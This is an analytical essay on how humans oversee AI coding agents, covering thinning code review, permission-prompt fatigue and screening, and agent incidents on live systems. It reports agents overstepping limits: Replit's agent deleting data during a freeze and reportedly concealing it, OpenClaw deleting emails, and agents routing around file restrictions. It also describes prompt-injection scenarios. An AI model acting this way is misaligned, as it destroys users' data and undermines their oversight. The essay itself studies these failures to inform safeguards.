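Open-source projects vary too much to show how review changes as the amount of agent-written code rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

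Developers reached the target in ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of requests as written by AI. The requests had grown longer, so developers had not reached the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

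The remaining human reviews also contained less. He and colleagues distinguish reviews with a written comment from silent approvals. The share of requests with a commented review fell from about 39% to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives approximate numbers for every 100 requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | April 2026 |
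|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number they approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, and almost all of this reviewer's extra work was approving requests without comment.

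A study by He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled requests were as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. Review became thinner for code by people and agents alike because there was more to review.

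The company did not get faster at careful review either. Among merged requests with a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by giving a smaller share of requests this kind of review. Late in the study, it also began to let an AI system review and approve some changes without a human check.

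### Did less review do harm?

At the company, reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble) fell slightly as a share of all requests. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, although the share of requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. They consider the merge rate poor evidence of quality anyway, because a project that checks less can merge the same share of worse code.

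The revert figures are better evidence. If silent reviewers had let through many changes that broke the product, developers would have had to revert them. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and their data support that limited claim.

At April 2026 levels of AI use, He and colleagues estimate that a developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. By this estimate, reverts fell as a share of pull requests, but the company still had more reverts to deal with.

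Developers also fix many defects without reverting the change that caused them. If the online shop found that its discount applied twice after a customer edited the basket, it would probably fix that bug and keep the rest of the change. The company's bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, faster than pull requests overall, which would raise their share of a developer's pull requests from about 14% to about 20%.

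The extra fixes could mean that agents gave developers time to clear up old faults, or that the faults were new. He and his colleagues had no records that could show which. They also warn that AI tools write more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise.

The researchers looked for repairs soon after a merge. Within seven days, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository if the merged request was AI-labelled. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs. The test misses any defect that a colleague repaired or that took more than two weeks to surface, the longest period examined. The sharpest rise in AI-written code came after November 2025, so most of that code was less than six months old when the study ended.

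Duplicated code is an example of damage that would take longer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, examined 617 pull requests in the repository of crewAI, an active open-source project. They used a language model to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists even if their wording differs. They then gave each request a score:

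score = the highest similarity between any function it adds and any function already in the repository.

If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches have similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, its score is 0.9. Agents' pull requests had an average score of 0.287, compared with 0.153 for those written by humans.

Suppose the shop's agent writes its own function to total an order, although the checkout already has one. Both functions give the right total, every test passes, the reviewer approves the pull request, and nobody has a reason to revert it. A year later the tax rate changes and a developer updates only the function they know about, so some customers pay the wrong amount.

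The comparison does not adjust for the number of functions a pull request adds, and a request that adds more has more chances of a high score. All the scores come from one repository, and Huang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicates later caused defects.

They also suspect that reviewers become less vigilant because agents' code looks plausible. Their evidence comes from a wider set of Python projects, where an automatic classifier found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' pull requests than in comments on human ones. Tone is a poor measure of vigilance, since a reviewer may point out a serious fault in neutral words. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reviewer who calls reviews of AI-written code "purely transactional" and feels free to be blunt because there is no author to teach. A reviewer with that attitude could write emotionless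 comments without paying less attention.

The flat revert rate thus makes quick and obvious harm unlikely. Slow harm remains plausible, but neither study measured it.

### Silent approvals before agents

Perhaps little was lost, because much code review was already a formality. At He and colleagues' company, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment before the mandate, when AI wrote very little of the code. In the shared repositories on GitHub, about 69% of human-written pull requests had no comment from a person.

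These figures suggest that colleagues did not discuss every change in the past either. They don't explain why the share of reviews with comments nearly halved at the company, since that is a change from its own earlier practice. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have checked the change, since a correct change may need no comment.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* analysed 1.02 million reviewed requests in 207 GitHub projects and found that decisions were often faster when agents took part in the review, but review quality did not improve. This is evidence against a more favourable explanation for the drop, that review agents now make the routine comments first and leave people less to add. If agents had taken over the routine points and freed people for harder ones, quality should have risen.

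Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not the code had traceable AI use. The paper takes this as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention. But the figure would also fall if pull requests got longer and reviewers wrote as many comments on each one as before.

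Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security-related pull requests from agents. Maintainers merged these less often than agents' other requests and took longer over them. This suggests that approval is not only a formality and that maintainers are more cautious with risky code, though part of the delay may be waiting time. Rejection was more closely associated with complexity and wordiness than with explicit security topics, so maintainers may also reject requests they find hard to read.

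### Why records cannot measure detection

If people review the riskier changes, as they should, a company would get a misleading picture of its reviewers by comparing later defects in the changes people reviewed with those in the changes nobody reviewed.

Suppose a company has 1,000 risky changes, of which 200 are defective. Reviewers catch 100 of the defective changes and approve the other 900 changes, which include the remaining 100 defective ones. The company also merges 1,000 routine changes without review, and 20 of those are defective. Among the merged changes, 11% of the reviewed ones and 2% of the unreviewed ones would be defective. Review would appear to make code worse, even though it had kept out 100 defective changes.

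Adjusting for the size and type of each change would help only to the extent that they account for the risk. The company could instead choose at random which changes get a human review, so that the two groups were alike beforehand. Even then it could not calculate a detection rate, because it would not know how many defects there were to find, as the experimenters who planted faults did. The record studies also can't show how many errors human reviewers caught or missed, although they can show that a person left no trace on most agent requests.

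### Someone to answer for the code

Approval also settles who is responsible for a change after it is merged. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they handle AI-written pull requests, and 78% had reviewed at least ten. Before starting a review, 41.8% require evidence that a known person will maintain the code, and 32.2% look for an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent explained, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output".

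These reviewers think even a correct change needs an owner who will answer questions about it, repair it when another part of the system changes, and deal with complaints. A long-standing colleague who writes code by hand usually becomes the owner without discussion. The person who submits an agent's pull request may never have read it and may not return after the merge.

Even when tests passed, many respondents still wanted a human explanation. For a change that claims to reorganise code without altering what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written version without further explanation if the automated checks had passed, compared with 19.7% for an AI-written version. Rahman and colleagues caution that some of the difference may be due to wording and order, because the question about AI mentioned human explanation and always came second.

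Hora and Robbes, as cited by Rahman and colleagues, found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

An approval can assign responsibility even when the reviewer finds no errors. In the requests that Cynthia and colleagues studied, the developer who had asked for the work nearly always merged it, so there was an obvious person to contact if it failed. That is useful even if the developer only ratified the agent's report. Being responsible may also lead some people to check more carefully, because they expect to deal with the consequences.

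Making someone responsible for code helps less if they don't understand it. The developer who shipped a feature in Go after a month with the language can be accountable for it, but may be unable to fix it in an emergency. One respondent therefore asks who will own a change after the merge, and doesn't consider it ready for review if no person can explain or maintain it. Someone has to study the code to meet that condition, and may notice errors while doing so.

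The survey relies on reviewers' own accounts of what they require, which may be stricter than their actual habits. Two thirds (66.5%) said they want an AI-written request to pass its tests before they review it. The developers in Cynthia and colleagues' data merged between a tenth and a fifth of their agents' requests without running any checks, but these were different people, many of them merging their own agents' work, so the figures don't contradict each other. Rahman and colleagues did not follow the changes after approval, and it is still unknown whether code with a named owner ends up with fewer defects.

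## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Many agents ask the user for permission before an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email, unlike a merged change, which the owner can usually repair later. This lets the user prevent harm. But each prompt covers only one step of unfinished work, and a user may have to answer dozens or hundreds of them in a day. Many users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

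### A day with a simulated assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal assistant. Over one scripted day, the assistant proposed 18 actions as it sorted the user's inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and wrapped up the trip plans. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach actions, which the user's request did not call for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

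One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For another 44, an AI model screened the actions, letting eight run and passing ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. Before the day began, the remaining 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Only "ask" led to a prompt. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically. The description of each action was the same for everyone.

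| | Approval of every action | Model screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Overreach actions that ran | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |

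People who approved or rejected each action did more than ratify the assistant's proposals. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions but only 40.3% of the overreaching ones. By the formula from the background section, overreach fell from 39% of the proposed actions to 21% of those that ran.

Some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. In this group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which is harmless and might be welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate for overreach drops to 32%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read their private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

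In the screening group, the model had picked out every overreach action, and participants knew that the assistant would ask for approval only when it was unsure. They still approved nearly half of the overreach actions. Blocking the ten doubtful actions instead of asking would have stopped every overreach action, but also three necessary ones, including the ride to the airport.

### Rules that postpone the decision

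Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than model screening. The difference from screening was no longer statistically reliable after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants mostly used the rules to put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, a person had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

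Both actions covered by the private-information rule were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable to leave the decision for later. But people didn't always stick to their earlier intentions when the prompt appeared. Before the simulation, participants had answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. In 56 cases, a person who had answered "never" to an overreach action later received a prompt for it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

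Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so asking them how safe they felt would not have shown that standing rules protected them less.

### Why the approval rates are not comparable

The approval rates of 66.8% and 40.3% are not directly comparable because the groups answered different prompts. People with standing rules saw an overreach action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category, while everyone in the other two groups had to decide on all seven. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that people answer prompts less carefully once they have set rules.

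Suppose ten people consider whether an assistant may read their messages, and four would refuse. If all ten receive a prompt, 60% approve. If two of the four choose "never" in advance, only eight receive the prompt and six approve, which is 75%. The approval rate rises because two refusals are no longer counted, even though nobody has become less careful.

The last row of the table avoids this problem because it includes all seven actions for every person. The gap there is still about 20 points, so who received the prompts does not fully explain the weaker protection. The reason is less clear. People may have felt that they had already taken precautions by setting rules, but Yan did not ask them.

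Yan also recruited some people later and assigned all of them to standing rules. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the gaps were 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the late recruits did not cause them, but only 16 of those 94 had standing rules. The session took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk, so people might guard their own bank records more closely.

### What a prompt leaves out

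Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages". A coding agent's approval prompt often contains a command instead, and the user has to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The harm was confirmed in 158 of them, and the rest described a possible attack or a weakness.

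In one example, an agent asks to run "cargo build", a routine command that compiles a program. The program depends on a package that an attacker has tampered with. During the build, the package reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and changes the user's command-line settings. The approval prompt would look the same if the package were harmless, so even an attentive user could only ratify the request.

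The agent may be unable to warn the user either. In 68% of cases where the reports included the agent's reaction, it had carried on as if nothing was wrong. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these figures don't measure how often prompts hide a harmful effect in ordinary use.

Refusing a command may not prevent its effect. In 77 of the reports, agents could get around a restriction on their built-in file tools by using the command line. For example, if a user stops an agent from reading a file with one tool, the agent may print the file with another.

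A sequence of steps can also be harmful even when each step looks acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see that sending it breaks the original instruction.

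The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged six legitimate actions and six that broke the user's instructions. The first and simplest prompt had a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but displayed the action's consequence above the buttons, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It did not state whether this broke the instruction.

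| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time | Unsafe share of approved actions if 20% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 13% |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 11% |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 8% |
| Same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 7% |

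Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on how several steps were linked, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the last two prompts. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events.

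All the consequence statements in this experiment were correct. In practice, software would have to work out the consequences from a record of the agent's actions. In a separate test of 120 violations, the researchers' program detected 107, flagged six as having too little evidence to decide, and missed seven. A reviewer who relied on its statements could easily approve those seven, because the prompt would give no sign of a problem.

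### How professionals answer prompts

Software practitioners understand commands better than Yan's participants, but also see far more commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. These answers could overlap.

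Among practitioners, 76.6% check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it works only when the danger is visible. Reviewers could miss a malicious package inside a routine build, because the request would be neither unexpected nor obviously destructive.

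A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need a way to rule out a whole approach as well as a single command.

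The survey relies on self-reports and did not test whether the careful readers catch more. The best available test of detection comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automated check will replace most permission prompts in Claude Code for many subscribers, and describes an experiment that supports the change.

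Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a language model screens the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so having a person check everything it allowed would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

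The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they risked little by clicking "approve". Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands they refused, so we cannot calculate how well they distinguished good commands from bad. Still, most of them approved the command even though the danger was visible in the prompt.

People refused unsafe actions much more often in the experiments where such actions were common. In Yan's first group, 7 of 18 actions were overreach, and people refused 60% of the overreaching actions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of all actions were unsafe, and people refused 45% of the unsafe ones with the simplest prompt. Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command in a whole session. The tasks and participants also differed, but the rarity of unsafe actions could plausibly explain part of the difference, and dangerous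 commands are also rare in ordinary work.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic also has records from real users, who approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if that share were harmless and useful. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of inattention.

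Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. They may pay more attention to plans, which are less frequent and easier to relate to what they want. They may also reject a plan because they have thought of something better, so the 39% does not measure how many errors they found.

Many users remove the prompts. As of June 2026, 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing certain shell commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Programmers who face many more prompts than Yan's participants often choose "allow" in advance, whereas Yan's participants left most decisions open by choosing "ask".

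Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained a serious, harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is consistent with the experiment but adds little to it. Users had chosen their own settings, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and a language model graded the harm.

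### From approving to interrupting

An Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that people approve fewer steps and interrupt more often as they gain experience with Claude Code, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval about 20% of the time, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. A jc-aiwiki summary gives interruption rates of 5% for people with about ten sessions and around 9% for experienced users.

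Trust is only part of the reason users stop approving each action. Claude Code originally required these approvals, and some users may have preferred independence from the start and changed the setting when they learned how. Anthropic gives this caveat in the study, which the Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

The rise in interruptions could mean that experienced users supervise more actively. Some of the extra interruptions may instead replace refusals, since users who have switched off the prompts can stop the agent mainly by interrupting it. It is also unclear from the figures whether people interrupted because they had noticed an error or because they had changed their minds.

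Interrupting also requires the user to notice a problem without being asked. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet process would rarely matter. It would matter for the longest turns, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, while 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring.

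### Fewer prompts or better prompts

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents causes much of this. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging each action, tracking a long plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. Agents produce information faster than anyone can review it, so people fall back on quick judgements. They also get worse at reviewing over time.

The paper adds that this decline could affect training. Tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so a company that treats approvals as evidence that its agent did well would train the next version to produce more of them. That would make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. Salerno and colleagues have a related concern about software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because someone who clicks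 "allow" fifty times may only be tired. Yan proposes letting software turn repeated decisions into a narrower rule, but only after the user confirms it.

One objection is that people will learn to review agents' actions, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The increase in interruptions may be a longer-term adaptation, but nobody has shown that it prevents more harm.

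Another reply is that people would stay attentive if agents asked less often and at better moments. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend setting limits within which an agent can act freely, letting software check whatever needs no human judgement, and grouping related actions for a person to review together. But they think better tools are not enough, because explanations can be wrong and a tired person may not read them. They also want organisations to provide breaks, rotate reviewers and stop rewarding people for approving as much as possible.

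Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce approval requests by building a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can work without interruption, and the user can review the actual effects at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer requests to the user. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. The filesystem can't undo a password leak once an attacker has the password.

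Waiting until the end to review can be a problem even when the user can undo everything, because an early mistake may spoil the work that follows. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 48 people preferred to confirm intermediate steps, though this does not show that they caught more errors that way.

The evidence for just reducing the number of prompts is weak. In Yan's experiment, people who received about ten prompts approved more overreach than those who received 18, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, so they would have missed most of them even if they had stayed as attentive throughout.

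Better prompts made a larger difference in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but they took about twice as long to answer. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes of a working day, compared with 27 minutes for the simplest kind. Few developers would spend 33 seconds on every file an agent wants to edit. People will have time for informative prompts only if agents ask less often, so something else has to decide which actions need one.

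Automated screening can make that selection, though imperfectly. In tests described in Anthropic's earlier post, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. At those rates, auto mode would stop about four dangerous actions and four harmless ones, and the fifth dangerous action would run without anyone seeing it. A person could spend a few minutes on each of the eight stopped actions, about half of which should be refused.

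When Claude Code blocks an action, it normally tells the agent to find a safer way, and involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic recommends that people still review an agent's high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's testers did not work on such systems, so the experiment does not show how well an expert would judge a command that could bring down their own company's service.

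A company could test its reviewers by planting harmless test prompts among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such checks, which they call canaries, and suggest that a missed one could lead to a break or a change of reviewer. They warn that a manager could use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers would also learn to expect the tests if they were frequent, which is the usual drawback of planted errors.

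## Agents working on live systems

On a live system, which customers or staff are using, a careless approval can do damage within seconds. Some agents also act without waiting for approval. Reviewers therefore have fewer chances to stop a mistake in operations work, which keeps these systems running, than in code review.

Suppose the online shop asks its agent to clear old test orders out of the database. If the agent writes a script and opens a pull request, a colleague can read the script and reject it before any orders are deleted. If it instead runs the deletion on the live database, the orders are gone before anyone reviews the work, and a reviewer who rejects it can restore them only if someone kept a copy.

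The shop's owner may also depend on the agent to learn what happened. A database can keep a log of changes that serves the same purpose as a diff, but an owner who doesn't know where to find the log has only the agent's unverified claim that it removed 40 test orders.

Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% ended in permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for instance from backups, and 31% were easy to repair. Most users noticed the harm at once, but 10% realised only later. These cases involve files that an agent reached from the user's own machine. People are also more likely to report a painful loss than a trivial one, so the 40% is probably too high for ordinary mistakes.

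### The Replit deletion

Replit is a service that builds and hosts apps from written requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days using Replit's agent to build an app around a database of business contacts, and the agent deleted the contacts.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes as an instruction not to change any code without his permission. SaaStr's own account reports eleven warnings in capital letters against unauthorised changes. In the video that The Register quotes, however, Lemkin mentions the eleven warnings after complaining that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear which behaviour the warnings were about.

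Replit's software did not enforce the freeze. The agent could still write to the live data because Replit used one database for both development and the published app, which Lemkin hadn't realised. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from database queries and then ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,190 company records.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". A language model composed that explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of what led to the commands. The trajectory would be better evidence, but as The Stack points out, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

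Lemkin found the loss by looking at the project. He came back after the freeze and the records were gone, according to a Fast Company passage quoted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He asked the agent only after that, and it admitted to running unauthorised commands and ignoring the instruction to wait for approval. SaaStr says the agent had first tried to conceal the deletion. Lemkin already had reason to distrust its messages, having complained of fake data, fake reports and false statements about a unit test.

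The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore it. But on 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) says Lemkin recovered the data manually, while the Fast Company passage credits Replit. Vanlightly, an engineer, says Lemkin went against the agent's advice.

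SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. An agent without that access could make the same statement without trying to mislead. Replit's public quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes, so anyone who had read it would have had a reason to try a rollback.

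This false report made recoverable data look lost, whereas most false reports in code review make unfinished work look finished. It could have been just as harmful, because a user who believes it may stop looking for a backup and start rebuilding the database by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion if he had known what he later learned.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within 72 hours, by SaaStr's count, he announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, improve its restore function, give the agent access to the company's documentation, and add a mode in which the agent could only discuss and plan. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the database separation as a beta release at that point.

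Separating the development and live databases would have prevented this particular loss. According to Replit's current documentation, an agent's session connects to the development database, while the published app connects to the live one. Access to documentation should make the agent's advice on recovery more accurate, but the user would still be relying on the agent's own account. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode is a real freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and he said the agent broke his latest one seconds later.

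### An instruction that the agent lost

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so, but it deleted hundreds of messages.

Yue had run the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the agent replaces earlier text with a shorter version. Yue believes that her instruction was lost in the process. She had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files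 and thought she might have missed one, so the cause is not settled.

Compaction has removed instructions in other cases. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model did not follow the user's instructions. In 28 of them, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context, and in 38 the model ignored it; some reports involved both. They point out that a better model alone can't solve the first problem, because no model can follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

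Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. This is close to what the older research calls complacency. But if compaction was the cause, paying more attention to the test inbox would not have helped her much, because she could not have found the problem in an inbox that small.

One user noticed her agent's deletions while they were happening but couldn't stop them from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her messages ordering the agent to stop. She had to run to the computer and kill the agent's processes. If an agent deletes four messages a second and its user needs 90 seconds to notice and reach the machine, it will have deleted 360 messages by then. Interrupting an agent can limit such a loss, but preventing it requires human approval before the agent deletes anything.

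Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote that it had saved a hard rule to its memory, requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. A rule in a memory file may survive the next compaction better than a chat message would, but it is still only an instruction to the model and does not remove the agent's ability to delete email.

Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asks what hope other people have if a director at Meta struggles with such agents. Expertise was of limited use here, though. Yue knew enough to ask for a checkpoint and diagnose a likely cause, but she was no more able than a beginner to make the agent wait.

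### Two disputed incidents at Amazon

In December 2025 a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage while an engineer was using Kiro, the company's own coding agent. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* summarises the Financial Times report on it. Unnamed employees said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which took one system down for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change, but it had the permissions of the engineer running it, which were broader than they should have been.

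AWS disputes that this was an AI failure. It told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The company calls the event "extremely limited" and says it affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* includes AWS's reply that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work.

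The two accounts are compatible, since the agent may have picked a bad action and the permissions may have let it through. AWS is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that engineer would at least have decided to delete it. AWS does not say in its explanation whether anyone saw and approved a request to delete the environment, so we can't tell from this incident whether a reviewer failed or never had the chance to intervene.

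Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer. A peer who approves each action could catch a command to delete an environment, but if the peer approves only the engineer's access, the agent could later issue that command without the peer seeing it.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that the site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, one of which blocked checkout and account access for six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one feature of a trend of incidents, according to a Financial Times report carried in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

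Amazon disputed that headline, telling Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. These outages are therefore not a reliable example of a company tightening sign-off, unlike the December incident, where Amazon announced the new review itself.

Amazon also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that, in that one incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". In a statement on its website, Amazon instead attributes the incident to a user error, unrelated to AI, that its systems allowed to spread further than it should have.

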